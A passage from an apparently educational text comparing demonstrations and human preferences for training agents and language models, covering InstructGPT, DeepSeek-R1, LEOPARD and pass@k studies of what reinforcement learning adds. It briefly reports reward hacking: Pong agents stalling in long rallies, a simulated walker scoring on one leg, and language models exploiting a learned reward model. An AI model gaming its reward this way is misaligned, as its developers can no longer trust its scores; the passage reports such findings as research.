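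Two teams in Minecraft's BASALT competition tried to add preference learning to the VPT models. This brought no visible benefit, but the teams had far less feedback and their methods were unfinished.

### What people can do, and how long it takes

The case for demonstrations is strongest when success is rare but somebody can already achieve it. An agent given twenty minutes of recorded play found rewards in Montezuma's Revenge that agents trained on thousands of comparisons could not. Sometimes the recordings already exist, as with the Minecraft videos, and when they don't, people can finish making them before training begins. Comparisons work best if people keep making them during training, because the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely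 long rallies.

Pure cloning has no reward model to exploit. It may copy a person's mistakes, but it doesn't search for behaviour that scores well and looks absurd. This advantage disappears once reinforcement learning begins, whether a person wrote the reward or a network learned it. In *PEBBLE*, a simulated walker with a hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg. The researchers used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on two. Comparisons can therefore repair a bad reward as well as create a new one.

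The case for preferences is strongest when most people can recognise success but few or none can achieve it, since judging play doesn't require a good player's reflexes. An agent trained on preferences alone can also outperform the people who train it without having to unlearn their habits. In Enduro, such an agent did better than one that also learned from a weak player's demonstrations.

When nobody can demonstrate a task, preferences help only if people can tell which early attempts are better. The robot learned to backflip this way because people could see partial flips and rank them easily. If such a task requires a long, exact sequence of actions with no visible progress until the end, people can't choose usefully between early attempts. The agent then has to find success by exploring, or someone has to divide the task into parts that people can judge.

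Human time depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Human contribution | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot backflip, Christiano and colleagues | 900 comparisons | Under an hour |
| Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues | Five recorded games and 6,800 comparisons | 20 minutes of play and about nine hours of judging |
| Finding objects in unfamiliar houses, Ramrakhya and colleagues | 77,000 demonstrations | 2,378 hours |
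| Following requests in a virtual house, Abramson and colleagues | 5.1 million marks, in addition to demonstrations | About 30,000 hours of video to judge |

The nine hours are an estimate, because a program made the comparisons in most of those runs. The first two tasks take place in a fixed setting, while the rooms and objects change in the last two. This variety probably explains more of the difference than the kind of feedback does.

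An hour of judging may also cost less than an hour of skilled play. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons would take five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft players $20 an hour. At these rates, an hour of play costs almost three times as much as an hour of judging, so demonstrations cost less overall only if they take about a third as many hours or fewer.

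### One reward model for both

Researchers usually combine demonstrations and preferences by training on the demonstrations first and the preferences afterwards. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) point out in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that the agent may forget what the demonstrations taught by the time it trains on preferences. Their method, LEOPARD, trains a single reward model on both throughout. It treats a good demonstration as better than anything the agent has done, and a failed demonstration as worse. People can also rank the demonstrations against each other.

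For each item $i$ in a ranking, the model predicts how likely a person would be to choose it over everything ranked below it:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{e^{\beta R_i} + \sum_{k \text{ below } i} e^{\beta R_k}}$$

$R_i$ is the total predicted reward of item $i$, and $\beta$ reflects how reliable the feedback is. When only one item is ranked below, this is the same formula as for an ordinary comparison. Suppose $\beta = 1$, a demonstration has a predicted total of 2, and three of the agent's attempts each have 0. The probability is then $7.39/(7.39+3) \approx 0.71$. Training pushes it towards 1 by raising the demonstration's predicted reward and lowering that of the attempts.

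LEOPARD outperformed the usual method, which trains a reward model on demonstrations and then on preferences, on all four tasks tested: two simulated robots, Lunar Lander, and a small grid world with a cliff. Each condition used 16 random seeds. The comparison isn't entirely equal, because LEOPARD also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the other method can't use.

They also tested which mix of demonstrations and comparisons works best when total feedback is limited. For instance, they compared a full set of demonstrations with half as many demonstrations plus half the usual number of comparisons.

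| Task | Best feedback |
|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Demonstrations only |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | Demonstrations only |
| Half-Cheetah | Demonstrations and preferences |
| Cliff Walking | Preferences with both good and failed demonstrations |

The results were noisy, but demonstrations combined with preferences did consistently well, which makes the combination a reasonable choice when we don't know in advance what will work. A trained agent supplied the demonstrations and a program supplied the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback is easier for people to give. The demonstrations affected only the reward, and the agent started from random weights, so the experiment didn't test a warm start.

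*MAVRL* (2026) maps the rewards that a model learned in a grid world and shows why demonstrations and comparisons can complement each other. With demonstrations, the model learned precise rewards along the expert's path but remained uncertain about most of the grid. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the model to give high rewards to squares that agents often pass through on the way to the goal. An agent trained on such rewards might stop halfway, much as the agents in Montezuma's Revenge got stuck in places that annotators had found promising. When the model learned from both, along with numerical ratings and signals to stop, it closely reconstructed the true reward.

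## Do language models need demonstrations before reinforcement learning?

A language model is a policy too. Its observation is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a network that picks tokens at random writes any particular 200-token answer with probability $10^{-1000}$. Many different answers may be correct, but the network would almost certainly never produce one, so rewarding correct answers would teach it nothing.

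Developers avoid this by first training the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of human text. This pre-training uses the behavioural cloning loss, with the writers as demonstrators, so language models already start reinforcement learning as clones of human writers. It is an open question whether they also need *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), further cloning on example answers to the kind of task they will practise. In Minecraft, an agent given similar extra cloning on early-game videos went on to make a diamond pickaxe, while an agent without it stopped at iron ore.

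### The InstructGPT sequence

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pre-trained model that often failed to do what users asked. They turned it into InstructGPT in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 comparisons. A reward model trained on these with the Bradley-Terry formula.
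3. The imitated policy trained with PPO on the predicted reward, using another 31,000 prompts and a KL penalty for moving away from the policy of step 1.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Models trained by imitation alone performed better than GPT-3 but worse than those trained with the full method.

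Every reinforcement learning run started from the policy trained to imitate demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether that first step was necessary. The demonstrations also affected the reward model, because most of the answers that people ranked came from policies trained on demonstrations.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pre-trained model without demonstrations, using problems whose answers a program can check. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers.

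For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compared each answer's reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If two of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model can't learn from them, as in Montezuma's Revenge before the agent reaches the key.

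The pre-trained model already answered correctly often enough for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it was correct in 15.6% of attempts. On a question with that success rate, 16 attempts include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score to 77.9%, above the average for human competitors.

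R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Guo and colleagues therefore began training DeepSeek-R1 on a few thousand "cold-start" examples. To make these demonstrations, they took correct answers that R1-Zero had already found through reinforcement learning, and had people and another language model rewrite them in one language and a more conversational style.

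DeepSeek-R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT that included writing and other general tasks, and more reinforcement learning. The table gives scores at four points.

| Test | R1-Zero | Cold-start examples only | Cold start, then first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
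| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (users' preferences) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The cold-start examples mainly improved how the model followed instructions and presented its answers. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model was still behind R1-Zero in mathematics and science, though ahead in programming. The comparison isn't exact, because R1-Zero could write longer answers late in training. R1's first stage also included a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance. Because of that reward, the examples weren't the only reason language mixing fell. ARC Prize, an outside group, tested R1-Zero and R1 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and measured scores of 14%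 and 15%, respectively.

R1-Zero succeeded without a separate set of demonstrations, but its pre-training data already included demonstrations in the form of worked solutions. Guo and colleagues report that this data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Measuring what a model can find

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often finds solutions it used to find only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems.

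Suppose a test has two problems. The pre-trained model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 16% | 52% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the pre-trained model overtakes it at seven. With 100 attempts, the pre-trained model solves the second problem 87% of the time.

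Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers run a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers out of ten and $k=5$, this gives $1 - 56/252 \approx 78\%$.

### Evidence for more frequent, not new, solutions

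In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern as in the example across tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the starting models overtook the trained ones as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. In one run, they trained a model with seven billion weights on competition mathematics and tested it on new problems during training.

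| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in coverage came later. At 150 steps, the difference in pass@256 was too small to mean much, and three of the other five algorithms tested scored slightly higher than the starting model.

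Given many attempts, the starting model solved 23 of the AIME 2024 problems. A model trained from it solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model could also solve 19 of them. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting model's success. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the problems.

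A model trained to imitate long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its starting model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitation can add new solutions, while reinforcement learning only makes the model's existing solutions more frequent.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. He separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in eight complete attempts. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, so some apparently new solutions are luck. Yang therefore subtracted the cases where only the starting model succeeded.

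After this correction, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of them still qualified after he sampled more answers or read the solutions. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing answers within it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% on one group of problems and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with a limit of 64,000.

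### Problems the starting model did not solve

In other experiments, training produced solutions that were missing from large samples of the starting model's answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a noticeable share of the problems the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, even though training usually lowers pass@256 over all problems. The overall score can fall while the model gains new solutions if it loses more old ones. When training used only problems with no successes in eight initial attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's, but training on easier problems could lower it.

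A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of solving it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Sixteen failures are weaker evidence, because a model with a 5% success rate will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. This caveat applies to *PRISM* (2026), in which reinforcement learning steadily raised the success rate on programming problems that the model had initially failed 16 times.

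*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the starting model nor a GRPO-trained one solved. The starting model gave unusually low probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's 15 correct answers to these problems. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for two AIME 2024 problems, where their trained model's answers resembled those the starting model was most likely to write. Both samples are very small. Also, a starting model that is unlikely to write one correct solution might still be able to write a different one.

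The clearest case comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming tasks that the starting model never fully solved in the attempts tested. Training first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose suddenly, and by the end the model's pass@k had improved by almost 100 percentage points. The model learned these tasks without demonstrations. Like the item rewards in Minecraft, partial credit gave it something to learn from before its first complete solution, when a reward for complete solutions alone would have given it no signal.

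These results suggest that reinforcement learning can sometimes add new solutions. But for typical published models, Yang's corrected comparison is better evidence than a few selected successes, and it indicates that new solutions contribute little. Longer training, harder problems or partial credit could change that.

### One example solution or twenty-three

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT causes the loss of coverage. They pre-trained a model with one billion weights and saved copies along the way, then trained each copy with reinforcement learning, SFT, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

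After only 4 billion of the 50 billion pre-training tokens, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. The 18% excludes some runs started at this stage that didn't improve at all. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as reinforcement learning after SFT on one solution per problem.

Direct reinforcement learning also raised pass@32. Reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT caused the narrowing. SFT can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues trained their mathematics models without an SFT stage and still found a loss at large $k$. The two studies differ in their models and problems, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal a loss that appears at 256.

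The number of example solutions mattered a great deal. With about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT alone gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than direct reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT gave the best pass@1. A varied set of demonstrations therefore supplied solutions that the model did not find through reinforcement learning alone.

Task difficulty also mattered. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective than SFT. A model four times as large started from a higher score but didn't gain more from training. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pre-training increased the gain, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT. Extra demonstrations become less necessary if pre-training has included enough relevant material.

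### How examples can narrow the search

Suppose a model's correct answers use algebra on most problems and geometry on a few. If all the SFT examples use algebra, shifting probability from geometry to algebra lowers the cloning loss and may raise pass@1. But if a problem needs geometry, and the chance of a correct solution falls from 5% to 0.1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts falls from 56% to 1.6%, so reinforcement learning rarely has a success to reinforce on that problem.

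Several studies find that preserving variety during SFT helps later training. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, changed the SFT loss to encourage variety where several next tokens are reasonable. After reinforcement learning, two models trained this way scored on average 2.06 and 1.20 points higher across eight mathematics tests than they did with ordinary SFT. The gains were modest, but the change added very little computation.

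A better score after SFT doesn't guarantee a better final model, as the house-building clone in Minecraft also showed. *PriFT* (2026) compared ordinary SFT with a variant that weights tokens differently. The variant produced a stronger model before reinforcement learning, but that model improved less during it, particularly in pass@16. *PriFT*'s own method kept more variety and gave the best results after reinforcement learning.

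Reinforcement learning can also remove variety, as SFT does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept a median of 94% of the pre-trained model's variety, while those that went through SFT ended up with less. In one of the two SFT-trained families, reinforcement learning removed another 37% of the original variety on GSM8K. In the other, which had already lost most of its variety, reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks.

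Researchers still disagree about whether to keep SFT and reinforcement learning separate. Bansal and colleagues averaged the updates from both at each step, which gave the best pass@32 of the methods that used one solution per problem. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that separate stages do better than combined training if SFT preserves the variety of the model's outputs. Both results can be right, because Bansal and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SFT.

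### How the starting model limits exploration

A KL penalty puts a mathematical limit on how far training can move from the starting model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, consider rewards $R$ between 0 and 1 and a penalty with coefficient $1/\eta$. The best policy for a prompt $x$ then gives each answer $y$ a probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,y)}$$

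where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. No answer can become more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as it was. With $\eta = 5$, the limit is a factor of 148, so an answer that started at one in a million reaches at most about one in 6,700. An answer that started at zero stays there.

This limit probably doesn't explain the loss of coverage in the experiments above. R1-Zero's penalty coefficient was only 0.001, so applying the formula directly gives an $\eta$ of 1,000, which allows almost any change. Its training also replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps. Yue and colleagues left out the penalty in the run shown in the table, and pass@256 still fell.

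The number of attempts is a tighter limit. R1-Zero's training went through its questions 1.6 times and sampled 16 answers each time, or about 26 attempts per question. If a solution appears once in 10,000 attempts, 26 attempts will produce it for only about one question in 400. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces much of the lost coverage to problems that the starting model solves occasionally. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts all fail 85% of the time. Training then gets no signal to preserve the rare solution, and updates from other problems can make it rarer.

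Those other problems can also help, because a technique learned on an easy question may raise the model's chance of solving a harder one from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The starting probability on a single question therefore doesn't determine what the model can eventually learn. Bansal and colleagues found that a higher pass@k before training generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards, so measuring it first is a low-compute way to check whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning.

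### Differences from game agents

A pre-trained language model can often earn some reward already, so a small set of demonstrations helps it less than it would help an agent learning Montezuma's Revenge. The demonstrations can also remove useful variety from the model's outputs. Such a model is more like the behavior-cloned Minecraft agent than an Atari agent that starts with random weights.

Yue and colleagues point out that pre-training both helps and restricts exploration. Go and Atari agents can try unusual moves and still play a valid game, but most token sequences far from what a language model learned in pre-training are nonsense, so random variation seldom leads to a new method. They suggest that longer interaction with an environment that responds to each attempt might help, since their models wrote one answer and received one reward.

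Unlike most games, text also lets a program save any partial answer and continue from it as often as needed, without a simulator or a person to restore the position. For language models, the backward method that Salimans and Chen used on Montezuma's Revenge therefore needs only a correct written solution.

Finally, games usually have a score, but many requests to a language model have no answer that a program can check. Guo and colleagues found that long training on a learned reward model led to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, which had no reliable reward, they used human annotation to create examples for SFT and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
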